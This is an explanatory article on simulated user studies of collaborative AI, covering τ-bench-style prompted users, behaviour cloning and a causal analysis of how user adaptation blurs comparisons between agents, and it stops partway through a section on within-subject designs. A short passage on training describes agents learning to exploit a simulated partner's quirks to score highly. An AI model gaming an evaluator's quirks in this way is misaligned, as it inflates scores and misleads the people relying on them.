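# Simulated user studies of collaborative AI: what they isolate, what they can measure, and what they show about real people

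## What is a simulated user study?

A simulated user study tests an AI system that works with people, using a computer program in place of the person. Suppose a company has two versions of an assistant that manages calendars. Version A asks for confirmation before it moves a meeting, while version B moves the meeting and reports afterwards. The company gives each version to a different group of twenty people for a week and counts how many meetings end up at the right time. It then repeats the comparison but replaces the people with a program that has a list of appointments and preferences. The program sends requests to each version and answers any questions, five hundred times per version.

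Both tests measure a difference between A and B, but the two differences may not match. By Wednesday, the people with version B may have learned to word their requests carefully, since nothing will stop a wrong move, while the people with version A may press "yes" without reading. Their results reflect both the assistant's design and the habits they formed while using it. The program forms no habits. This leads to the claim we need to examine, that because a simulated user does not adapt to the assistant, any difference in results between two versions must come from the assistant. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) gave a similar reason in *Optimal Behavior Prior* for simulating the human player in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

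Researchers usually call the AI system under test the agent, and the program that stands in for the person a simulated user.

### Policy, adaptation and validity

A user policy is the rule by which a user picks an action or reply in each situation. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) defines it as a function from states to actions, where a state contains the task, the system, the user's characteristics (age, skill, preferences) and the history of the interaction. "Accept the first free slot before noon, otherwise ask for another day" is a small user policy. Because the state includes the history, the same policy can produce different replies to different versions of a system. If version A asks "which Tuesday?" and version B never does, the simulated user will answer that question only with version A.

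User adaptation is a change in that rule within the same user, caused by experience with the agent. Balog and Zhai cite a 2008 study by Smith and Kantor in which people with a degraded search system were as successful as people with a standard one, because they changed how they searched. Counting only successes would have made the two systems look equally good.

A study has internal validity when the thing it varied really caused the difference it found. If the company tests version A in March and version B in April, and the language model behind the simulated user is updated in between, the comparison loses internal validity because the change in the simulated user could explain the result as well as the change in the assistant. A finding has external validity when it holds for people and settings outside the study. A simulated user that processes every word of a confirmation message will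 make version A look good, but the advantage may disappear in an office where people skim. The claim about programs that do not adapt concerns only internal validity.

### How a simulated user picks its next action

The simplest simulated users follow hand-written rules. Balog and Zhai describe a classic simulated search-engine user that clicks every relevant document it encounters, skips every irrelevant one, and stops when its effort reaches a set limit. Researchers can make such a program less perfect by adding adjustable parameters, such as a two-second delay before each click or a one-in-ten chance of clicking the wrong link. The policy is known exactly, so anyone with the rules can work out what the program will do and how often. Researchers are guessing, however, that people behave this way and that the parameter values are right. Yang and colleagues fitted some parameters of their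 simulated cook to human data and chose others by hand.

Behaviour cloning builds the simulated user from recordings of people instead of rules. Researchers log what people did in each situation, train a neural network to predict the action from the situation, and then let the network act. In Overcooked, it chooses among six actions: moving in one of four directions, waiting, and interacting. The network and the dataset can both be small. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains clones with two hidden layers of 64 units each, on between 9 and 14 recorded games per kitchen layout. Running the network still gives the exact probability of every action in every state, though not the reason for it. Researchers can only guess whether those probabilities match a person's in situations that the recordings do not cover. This matters when comparing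 agents, since a new agent may well lead the game into positions that two human players never reached.

Cognitive models start from a theory of how people perceive, think and move. *What Simulation Can Do for HCI Research* (Murray-Smith, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2022) recounts their use in human-computer interaction since the 1980s. Card, Moran and Newell's Model Human Processor of 1983 divided the user into perceptual, cognitive and motor components, and their GOMS models (goals, operators, methods and selection among methods) split a task into elementary events and added up the expected times. If reading a proposed meeting time takes 1.5 seconds, moving the mouse to the button 1.1 and clicking 0.2, such a model predicts 2.8 seconds per confirmation. Some recent models simulate the body and predict the path of an arm and its fatigue. The modeller knows the equations and the chosen parameter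 values exactly, but has to guess what the theory can leave out. Older models used Fitts's law, which predicts the time to reach a target from its distance and size, as a basic unit and ignored the small corrective movements within each reach. The 2022 paper reports that this proved too restrictive to explain important facts about how people adapt.

The fourth kind is a language model with a prompt that describes a goal and often a persona, a short sketch of who the user is. The standard example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents that *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes as well known and widely adopted. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has tools that read and change a database, plus a written policy on matters such as returns. GPT-4 plays the customer, using an instruction that the agent never receives. In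 one task, the model plays a shopper named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

At each turn, the benchmark's code adds the agent's latest message to the conversation and samples a reply from the model. The simulated customer has access to the instruction and the conversation, but not to the agent's work in the database. The episode ends and is scored when the model outputs a stop signal. The score is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, which in Davis's case are the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.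 Scoring doesn't require human judges because Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one outcome could be correct.

Replies vary from run to run. Yao and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which governs randomness, to 1.0 for the customer and 0 for the agent, so most of the intended variation comes from the customer's side. They use it to measure reliability with a metric called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task. With *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate for one task is

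C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*; the benchmark averages it over tasks. Six successes in eight runs give a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 15/28, about 0.54. So "the same user" in τ-bench means the same model with the same instruction, whose wording differs every time.

For a prompted user, then, the researcher knows the prompt, the model version, the settings and the full transcript. The policy itself is the guess. No one can read from the sentence "you are in debt and sad today" what the model will do when an agent offers store credit, and the model may not follow the prompt at all. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, had two annotators check each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated user:

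| Domain | Conversations | With any user error | With an error that blocked the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The last column is troubling because an agent can fail those tasks through no fault of its own. Barres and colleagues credit the better telecom figure to a change of design. The simulated telecom customer has a mock phone with tools such as an airplane mode switch, and the state of the phone limits what the customer can do or report. That explanation is plausible, but the telecom tasks also differ from the others in content, and the study didn't test whether giving the airline customers similar tools would reduce their errors.

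A persona adds another guess to the simulation. Barres and colleagues gave some simulated telecom customers an "easy" persona, a 41-year-old office administrator at ease with ordinary phone functions, and others a "hard" one, a 64-year-old retired librarian who is overwhelmed by technology. A third group had no persona. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian, as one would expect, but with no persona they did about as well as with the librarian, or worse. Leaving out the persona is evidently not a neutral choice, though some of the gap may come from the tasks, since there were only 114 and each group got a different random share.

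### Training an agent and testing one

A simulated user can be used to train an agent or to evaluate it. In training, the agent practises with the simulated user over many rounds and changes its behaviour to score higher. In evaluation, the simulated user is used to measure how well the finished agent performs, which causes problems if the same program was also used for training.

An agent that scores as high as possible with a given partner is a best response to that partner, including its quirks. Suppose the simulated calendar user always accepts the third slot offered. An agent trained with it will learn to put the easiest slot third and will score very well in a test with the same program, but real people don't have this habit. Yang and colleagues warn that in collaboration, training against a human model rewards the agent for exploiting the model's biases, often through situations that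 human pairs do not produce.

Studies usually train an agent with one simulated user and evaluate it with another. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* splits its human recordings 70 to 30, trains one clone on each part, and reserves the second clone for evaluation. This stops an agent from scoring well by exploiting quirks that only the first clone has. But the clones may still share mistakes, because they have the same architecture and come from the same recordings. The second clone is also trained on only three to five games per layout.

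There is another reason to keep training and evaluation separate, which would hold even with unlimited data. Bernard and Balog (2024) argue in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* that the two require different qualities in a simulated user. For training, the simulated user's policy should be as similar as possible to that of real users, so that the agent meets the replies it will meet later. For evaluation, the agent's score with simulated users should predict its score with real ones. When they compared simulators on both measures, they found several cases in which one simulator was more similar to real users than another but worse at predicting the agent's score with them. This can happen when a simulator copies most turns of a conversation faithfully but gets wrong the one turn on which success depends.

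Their worked example shows what accurate prediction requires. Two agents score 0.10 and 0.20 with real users. One simulator puts them at 0.05 and 0.80, another at 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the agents correctly, but the first reports a gap of 0.75 where the true gap is 0.10, while the second gets the gap right and is off by 0.05 on each agent. Balog's tutorial with Zhai, from the same year, sets a looser standard for relative comparisons, requiring a simulator only to identify the relative differences between systems. Which standard applies depends on the decision. A company that wants to know which version is better could use either simulator. If version B costs twice as much to run and the company wants to know whether it is worth the money, the first simulator would greatly overstate the improvement.

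### From dialogue research to agent benchmarks

Simulated users are much older than language models. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) traces them in information retrieval to 1965, when Blunt used simulations to measure the efficiency of a retrieval system. Research on spoken dialogue turned to them around the end of the 1990s. Young in 1999 and Levin and colleagues in 2000 described a conversation between person and machine as a Markov decision process, a series of states in which each choice by the system leads with some probability to a next state and earns a reward. A system can learn good choices by trial and error, but it needs far more conversations than human callers will sit through. Simulated callers can supply them. Balog and Zhai note that simulation became the predominant way to train dialogue policies, while its use for evaluation received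 much less study. Dialogue research therefore gives more support for training systems with simulated users than for evaluating systems with them, and the claim that simulated users isolate the agent is about evaluation.

Human-computer interaction was slower to take up simulation, partly because many in the field held that usability tests with people were quicker and more valuable. Murray-Smith and colleagues argue against that view. One of their reasons is that simulation can reduce the need for large trials. Williamson and colleagues, for example, simulated pedestrians under different levels of sensor error to choose the width of the angle within which a handheld navigation device should tell a pedestrian "you are pointing the right way". The alternative was repeated trials with large groups of people. Murray-Smith and colleagues also expect that, for vulnerable users, it may soon be considered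 unethical to propose an experiment before a rigorous simulation has reduced the uncertainty about its outcome. They also observe that recommender systems that do well on historical logs often go wrong with real users. Unlike a log, a simulated user can respond to a new recommendation.

They also report the objections that simulations are expensive to build, represent human thought and perception too crudely, and miss the physical and social setting. They reply that the investment saves time and money in the end, which answers only the first objection. To the other two they reply more modestly that researchers can at least use a concrete model with known weaknesses to see which theory or data to improve. Their case doesn't require a user who stays fixed, so it would hold even if the claim about isolation turned out to be false.

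Language models then removed most of the work of building a simulated user that can talk. Gohsen and colleagues report that in 2025 the field of information retrieval held its first three shared tasks (competitions on a common problem) that used or built simulated users. In one of them, a simulated debater based on the model Llama 3.1 argued with the contestants' systems, and sometimes offered counterarguments that supported the other side. Benchmarks for agents also adopted simulated users. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) groups these benchmarks in a separate category, which includes τ-bench, its successor τ²-bench, and UserBench, where the user reveals preferences only gradually.

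*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned the simulated customer in τ-bench into a caller who speaks, with a choice of accents and background noise. Settings control how patient the caller is and how readily the caller interrupts, according to *𝜏³-Bench*, the 2026 release announcement from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. The release also corrected older airline, retail and telecom tasks, some of which had listed the wrong actions as the right answer.

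## How does user adaptation blur a comparison between two agents?

Suppose the company with the two calendar assistants has finished its test with people. Version B put 75% of meetings at the right time, and version A, which asks first, put 60%. By then, people using B had formed the habit of writing careful requests, and people using A had formed the habit of answering "yes" automatically. The company wants to know how much of the 15-point difference comes from the assistant and how much comes from these habits.

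Some notation makes the question precise. Let J(*a*, *u*) be the average score of agent *a* when it works with a user who follows policy *u*. Let *u*A be the policy that people settle into with A, and *u*B the one they settle into with B. The trial compares each agent in the hands of people who are used to it, so it measures the total effect:

J(B, *u*B) − J(A, *u*A).

Now add and subtract J(B, *u*A), the score of the new agent with people who still have their old habits. The total splits into two parts:

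[J(B, *u*A) − J(A, *u*A)] + [J(B, *u*B) − J(B, *u*A)].

The first bracket is the fixed-user effect, in which the agent changes and the user policy stays the same. The second is the adaptation effect, in which the agent stays B and the user policy changes.

The trial shows only two of the four possible combinations of agent and habits. Suppose we knew all four:

| | Habits formed with A (*u*A) | Habits formed with B (*u*B) |
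|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60 | 50 |
| Version B | 55 | 75 |

These numbers are invented but plausible. People who are used to A send loose requests because they expect a question before anything happens. With B, some of those requests lead to wrong moves, and the score drops to 55. People who are used to B send one careful request and go back to work. If they get A instead, they leave its confirmation question unanswered, so the meeting never moves and the score is 50.

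With the user held at *u*A, B is 5 points worse than A, and adaptation adds 20. The company could also hold the user at *u*B. Then B is 25 points better than A, and adaptation, now measured with A as the agent, contributes 50 − 60 = −10. Both splits add up to 15. The effect with the user held fixed therefore depends on which user is chosen, and in this example even its sign changes. A researcher who builds a simulated user from the habits of A's users can correctly report that B is worse than A, while another who builds one from the habits of B's users can correctly report that B is much better.

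*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives the same two splits for any treatment that works partly through an intermediate variable, and neither split is more correct than the other.

### Why the sign can change

The two fixed-user effects differ by 25 − (−5) = 30 points. Written out, that difference is

J(B, *u*B) − J(A, *u*B) − J(B, *u*A) + J(A, *u*A).

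Statisticians call this quantity the mediated interaction. It is one component of VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out. With *u*A as the reference point, one of the four components is zero. Changing only the agent subtracts 5 points, changing only the habits subtracts 10, and changing both together adds an extra 30, so the total effect is −5 − 10 + 30 = 15. In this example, version B's entire advantage comes from the fit between the assistant and the way people have learned to use it.

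If the interaction were zero, the two fixed-user effects would be equal, and a simulation would give the same answer with either set of habits. The argument that simulated users isolate "the" effect of the agent is strongest in that case. At the other extreme, *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the patient recovers. A planning assistant that works from a user's written list of priorities could be like this. It would be useless until people learned to write such lists, and the lists would be useless with any other assistant. A study whose simulated users never write one would show no difference between this assistant and a bad one.

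Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that statistical analyses often treat this component as a nuisance, but argue that it can carry important clinical information. That case is even easier to make for collaborative AI, since a good fit between agent and person is usually the designer's goal.

### Is adaptation a confounder?

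In explaining why they simulated the human player, Yang and colleagues listed users' "level of adaptation to agent" among the "confounding factors" in studies with real people. In causal inference, a confounder is something that influences both which treatment people get and how well they do. If the company had let its staff choose a version, and the careful writers had chosen B, B would have scored higher even if the two versions were identical.

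Random assignment removes that problem because users' habits can't affect which agent they get. Adaptation happens after assignment and as a result of it, which makes it a mediator, a variable on the path from treatment to outcome. A mediator does not bias the total effect, so the 15 points are a fair estimate of what happens when people like these get B instead of A and have time to get used to it, although the company still can't explain the difference.

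In experimental design, researchers also call two effects confounded if they always vary together, so that no analysis can separate them. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, distinguish this usage from confounding as a bias in causal estimates. In a live trial the agent and the habits change together, so Yang and colleagues' wording is defensible in the experimental-design sense. But it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that live trials get the comparison between agents wrong.

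Comparing only people with the same habits, such as the careful writers in each group, is meant to correct for adaptation but can introduce a new bias. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can be biased. Suppose one person in five is conscientious, words requests carefully with either version, and scores 10 points higher for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as keeping a tidy calendar. Everyone else learns to write carefully with B but not with A. The careful writers in group A are then all conscientious, with a bonus of 10 points, while those in group B are the whole group, only a fifth of them conscientious, with an average bonus of 2. The comparison makes B look 8 points worse than it is. Random assignment made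 the groups comparable, but selecting people by a habit that the assistant helped to form made them differ in conscientiousness.

Adaptation becomes a confounder in the strict sense when people form habits with one agent before they start using the other. Suppose all participants use A for a week and then B for a day. They start with B while still following *u*A, so B scores about 55 and the company concludes that B is 5 points worse than A. The habits formed before participants used B, and they lower B's score but not A's. Researchers usually counterbalance by having half the participants start with B, but this can only even out experience gained during the study.

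Experience from before the study is harder to deal with. JumpStarter is a planning assistant that breaks a personal goal, such as moving to a new apartment, into subtasks and attaches the relevant information to each one. In *JumpStarter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), ten college students planned a goal of their own with both JumpStarter and ChatGPT, for up to 25 minutes each, in a randomised and counterbalanced order. On a seven-point scale, they rated their plans 5.9 with JumpStarter and 3.3 with ChatGPT. All ten already knew ChatGPT, and none had used JumpStarter. Zhang and colleagues say this familiarity favoured ChatGPT. If so, the gap would be wider among people with equal practice in both.

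That is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it, because it had no participants who were new to ChatGPT. Habits from earlier use can also hurt performance. One student reworked a single draft nine times in ChatGPT and forgot about the rest of the plan. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the linear chat format, but a habit from earlier chats could also have caused it. Familiarity with ChatGPT biases a comparison of the two designs at equal experience, but a prediction of what would happen if these students switched to JumpStarter now should take it into account.

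### Controlled and natural direct effects

Medical researchers face the same difficulty whenever a treatment changes what patients do. In an example from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), a drug gives patients headaches, for which they tend to take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease itself, or make the drug work better or worse. Here the drug corresponds to the new agent, and the aspirin to the users' new habits.

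Pearl distinguishes two ways of keeping the aspirin constant. For the controlled direct effect, the researcher gives everyone the same dose of aspirin and compares patients with and without the drug. For the natural direct effect, each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug. The two effects can differ for the same person. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might work for them only in combination with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because they would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing for them without aspirin. Their controlled direct effect at one tablet is positive.

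In the notation of the calendar example, the controlled direct effect at policy *u* is J(B, *u*) − J(A, *u*). Each policy has its own, so −5 and +25 are both controlled direct effects. The natural direct effect compares the two agents while each person keeps the policy they would have had with A. If A's users all settle into the same policy, *u*A, it equals the controlled direct effect at that policy, which is −5. Pearl shows that if their policies differ, the natural direct effect in simple models is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each policy is among A's users. Suppose 80% of A's users have the loose habits, for which B is 5 points worse, and 20% write careful requests, for which B is 25 points better. The natural direct effect is then 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 25 = +1.

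This average is correct only if the habits people form with A are unrelated to anything else that affects their scores, or if the researcher has measured and adjusted for those other traits. Without that adjustment, the conscientious people would bias the average, because they form different habits with A and their tidy calendars also affect their scores.

Whether a simulation estimates the controlled or the natural direct effect depends on where its users come from. A single simulated user, such as a τ-bench customer with one fixed instruction, gives a controlled direct effect at whatever policy that instruction produces. Real customers might not settle into that policy with either agent. A company that builds varied simulated users from the logs of A's customers, and runs both versions with all of them, is trying to estimate the natural direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential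 Treatments* (2012) treats the natural effect as a special case of a "standardized" one, in which the researcher chooses the distribution of the intermediate variable. Personas drawn from a census would give a standardized effect for that population, but it would have no special connection to what people do after a month with A or B.

The natural direct effect is very hard to measure in real people, because a person would have to use B while behaving exactly as they would have after getting A. Robins and colleagues call this combination "cross-world", because one person cannot receive two different treatments at the same time. Pearl notes that comparing two separate groups is not enough, even if they are carefully randomised, because nobody can see what a member of one group would have done in the other. Robins and Greenland add that even a crossover trial, in which the same people get both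 treatments in random order, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Naimi et al. (2014) cite the reliance on cross-world quantities as one reason the interpretation of natural effects remains disputed.

Simulation has an advantage here because a researcher can copy a simulated user. The researcher can let one copy interact with A until its behaviour settles, save it, switch off further learning, and run it with B. This measures J(B, *u*A) directly for the simulated user.

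It measures the program, however, and the aspirin example hides a further difficulty. An aspirin tablet is the same whether or not the patient is on the drug, but a user policy has to cover situations that only one of the agents creates. For example, version B sometimes reports that it has already moved a meeting to the wrong time. No one who has used only A has ever received such a report, so A's logs contain no information about whether A's users would correct the mistake, miss it, or stop using the assistant. The 55 in the table depends on what the simulated user does in that situation, so the researcher can calculate the fixed-user effect precisely and still be guessing about people where the two agents differ most.

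Robins and colleagues propose studying the question in real trials by splitting a treatment into components that researchers could assign separately. For the calendar, the company could build a third version that displays A's confirmation question but has already moved the meeting, as B would. People who press "yes" without reading would keep the habits they form with A while getting the actions of B, and an ordinary randomised trial could then measure something close to J(B, *u*A). This would work only until people noticed. Similarly, in an experiment with the image generator DALL-E, researchers took prompts that people had written for one version and ran them on another.

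### Which question needs which quantity?

Pearl matches each kind of effect to a decision. To judge whether a drug benefits patients who will go on using aspirin as they do now, one needs the total effect. To decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, one needs the controlled direct effects with and without it. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the headache from the drug, and wonders whether the drug will still work, needs the natural direct effect. The calendar company has similar decisions to make:

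| Question | Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Will results be better once people are used to B? | Total effect | +15 |
| What happens on the day B replaces A? | Fixed-user effect at *u*A | −5 |
| How much better is B than A for people with habits that suit B? | Fixed-user effect at *u*B | +25 |
| Should the company teach people the habits that suit B? | Effect of the habits, with the agent held fixed | +20 with B, −10 with A |

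A designer who asks why a method works needs the fixed-user effects. Pearl's example of a contraceptive pill shows why. The pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which also raise the risk. The total effect depends on how many women would otherwise become pregnant, so it varies between societies. The direct effect is a stable biological relationship that researchers can carry over to new populations. A defender of simulated users could make the same argument about an agent's design, whose merits shouldn't depend on how quickly one group of office workers learned to use it.

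The argument works when the direct effect is about the same at every level of the intermediate variable. In the calendar example, the effect ranges from −5 to +25, so a result at one level can't be applied to the others. A designer can check which case applies by running both agents with several quite different simulated users. If the difference between the agents hardly changes, it is reasonable to call it the effect of the design. If it changes a lot, a figure from one simulated user is of little use without a description of that user. The variation may then be more interesting than the average, because it shows which habits the new design depends on.

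Someone deciding whether to deploy B needs the total effect, which requires J(B, *u*B), the score with people who have become used to B. A study that holds users to their old habits cannot measure that score. If the company saw only the −5, it would cancel a version that would have served its staff better, and if it saw only the +25, it would expect too large an improvement. A live trial can also miss the total effect if it is too short. One that ends on the first afternoon measures something close to the fixed-user effect at *u*A.

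Some users never adapt to an agent because they rarely use it. A person who calls an airline's assistant once every two years brings habits from elsewhere and doesn't form new ones. For such callers, the effect of deployment is the fixed-user effect given the habits they bring, so a simulated customer who learns nothing is a reasonable model in that respect.

Whether people will be better off also depends on what J counts. In Smith and Kantor's experiment with a degraded search system, a negative fixed-user effect and a positive adaptation effect cancelled out, so the total effect on successful searches was close to zero even though people had to change how they searched. The calendar score could hide extra effort in the same way, since the 75% for version B doesn't include the minutes people spend wording each request so that nothing goes wrong.

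## Can a trial with real people separate the agent's effect from the user's adaptation?

To split its 15-point difference into the agent's effect and the user's adaptation, the calendar company needs a score that its trial didn't produce, such as that of people who formed their habits with A but now work with B. A simulated user can easily supply this score. There are also several ways to estimate it with real people, and one large experiment has measured all four combinations of agent and habits.

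### Do people really act differently with a different agent?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from shared control, in which a person steers a robot while software guesses the person's goal and corrects the steering. The guess is usually based on the assumption that people steer as they would without help. Aronson and Short (2024) tested that assumption in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* with 24 people, most of them students, who used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting around a screen. The ball could cross the window in under a second, so precise control was hard.

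Each person played for 60 seconds in each of three conditions, in an order that varied between people. Under direct control, the player's key presses controlled the ball. With assistance, the ball's velocity was the average of the player's command and the software's. Under "guided autonomy", the software steered alone and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the player wanted.

People popped more bubbles with each step up in assistance, and they also steered differently. Aronson and Short added up how far the direction of the key presses turned during a game, and the total differed significantly between every pair of conditions. They also asked players about their strategies after each game and sorted the answers into themes:

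| Theme in the answers | Direct control | Assistance | Guided autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific strategy | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Giving minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

One player with the assisted version "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". Another began the guided game with an old strategy and gave it up on realising that the keys no longer controlled the ball. Both described changing their rule for choosing which keys to press. Answers like these matter because a player who keeps the same rule may still press different keys when the ball moves differently.

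The study doesn't show how many of the extra bubbles came from people's new strategies. Under guided autonomy, probably very few did, since the software did the steering and a player could do well by mashing keys. Behaviour can therefore change a lot while the adaptation effect stays small, and researchers can't work out the size of that effect from a log of people's actions without the scores.

In their second study, Aronson and Short made adaptation necessary. Thirty people on a university walkway steered a robot arm towards cups of candy while the assistance pulled it towards places where there was no cup. They grasped a cup in 42 of their first 120 attempts. Each person made eight attempts, in two sets of four, and averaged 0.3 more successes in the later halves of the sets than in the earlier halves (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56), which is modest evidence of learning. Most people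 changed difficulty level between sets. The nine who stayed at the same level had 18 successes in 36 attempts in the first set and 16 in the second, but nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

In a follow-up, *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), Aronson and Short drop the assumption that users behave the same with and without help, and analyse the assistance as a dynamical system in its own right. This helps a designer understand the system the user has to work with, but it doesn't show how much of a difference in scores is due to the software and how much to the person.

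### Running old prompts on a new model

One way to separate the agent's effect from the user's adaptation is to record what people did with one agent and feed it to the other. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) did this with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online for a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded in advance. They excluded some people, mostly for not finishing the task, and analysed 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

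Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting each prompt. Participants did not know which version they had. Each saw one of 15 target images and had up to 25 minutes to reproduce it, using at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and measured how similar each was to the target. They used CLIP, a neural network that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, a fairly small gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. People with DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap in length grew from one attempt to the next.

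A few weeks later, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts from both groups on both models. They reran even the original pairings, so that any change in the models since the experiment would affect every combination alike. Setting the score of DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2 to zero, the results were:

| | Prompts written with DALL-E 2 | Prompts written with DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
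| Run on DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

The old prompts scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, which is 51% of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute the other 49% to people adapting their prompts to the new model.

This split holds the user at the old habits, as the one for the calendar assistants did, but the table also lets us hold the user at the new ones. On DALL-E 2, the adapted prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the old ones, a difference well within chance. If we take that figure at face value, moving the adapted prompts from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total gain. So the model accounts for about half of the gain when people write as they did for DALL-E 2, and for most of it when they write as they did for DALL-E 3. The shares differ because the longer, adapted prompts helped only with a model that could follow them.

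The 49% is also uncertain. Jahani and colleagues measured the model's part by comparing the same prompts on two models, which removes the differences between people. They had to measure adaptation's part by comparing prompts by different people, and chance differences between the groups made that estimate much noisier (p = 0.024, against less than 0.00000001 for the model's part). Working back from p = 0.024 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015 for adaptation's effect, so adaptation could have contributed very little of the gain or most of it.

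The replay holds the prompts fixed, but not the user's policy for writing them. Suppose someone's rule is "if a detail is missing from the image, describe it again at greater length". With DALL-E 3, different details would be missing, so this person would write a different second prompt while following the same rule. The replay counts this difference as adaptation, so the true adaptation effect could be smaller than 49%.

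Comparing first prompts avoids the problem, because nobody had seen an image or knew which model they had. Any difference in first-prompt scores beyond chance must come from the model. Jahani and colleagues report that people with DALL-E 3 did better from the start and kept their lead through all ten attempts. A live trial can therefore measure a fixed-user effect without any replay, by comparing two randomly assigned groups before either has had a chance to learn.

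The automatic rewriting was meant to do some of this work for people, but it removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 (95% interval 40% to 76%) because GPT-4 often added unwanted details or changed what the person had asked for.

How much adaptation matters depends heavily on the task. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, since published in *Information Systems Research* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026), also covers an open-ended creative task in its final abstract. In that task, the gains came mainly from the model, and adapted prompts played a limited role. Automatic rewriting could also help modestly when it suited the goal of the task. The two experiments together involved about 37,000 prompts, according to Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes*. Careful wording plausibly matters more for copying a specific picture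 than for making something pleasing, so the 49% shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work. That figure also covers only a single upgrade between two models that are now old, and at most 25 minutes of learning.

### Why replay fails in a conversation

The replay worked because the interface processed each prompt independently, as participants knew. Neither DALL-E model's response to the seventh prompt, for example, depended on the first six.

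A person's recorded messages to one version of an assistant can't simply be replayed to another. Suppose version A of the calendar assistant asks, "Shall I move the budget review to Thursday?", and the person replies, "Yes, but after lunch." That reply doesn't fit version B, which never asked and may already have moved the meeting to Thursday morning. If so, the person would need to object, but the recording contains no objection. The person's later messages also all respond to what version A said or did.

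Researchers can still replay a recorded dialogue one turn at a time. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a Helper gives instructions and a Worker chooses and places pieces on a board. To compare GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as Workers without new live sessions, the researchers gave each model the recorded dialogue up to some point and the Helper's next instruction, then noted the model's choice. That choice had no effect on the rest of the dialogue, because every turn they tested came from the recording.

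This method can show which model responds better to a given instruction after a given history, but not which would finish the task sooner, because a model that makes an early mistake never has to deal with a confused Helper afterwards. The histories may also come from sessions with a different model, so the model under test continues a conversation it might never have had.

Even replaying single turns did not exactly reproduce the original behavior. As a check, the researchers replayed turns from GPT-4.1's original conversations on GPT-4.1 itself. The replays matched the original decisions on whether to act in 95% of cases, but on which piece to choose in only 86%. The replay packed the whole dialogue into one prompt, which may explain some of the disagreement. A small difference between two models in such a test could easily come from the method rather than the models.

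In conversations, replay is safest with the opening message, because it wasn't written in response to either agent. To replay later messages, the researcher has to decide what the person would have said next, which means building a simulated user from recorded sessions.

### Giving both agents to the same people

In many studies, each participant uses both agents, and the order is counterbalanced so that general improvement or tiredness over the session affects both agents equally. The main advantage of this design is precision, because people differ greatly in skill and comparing each person with themselves removes those differences.

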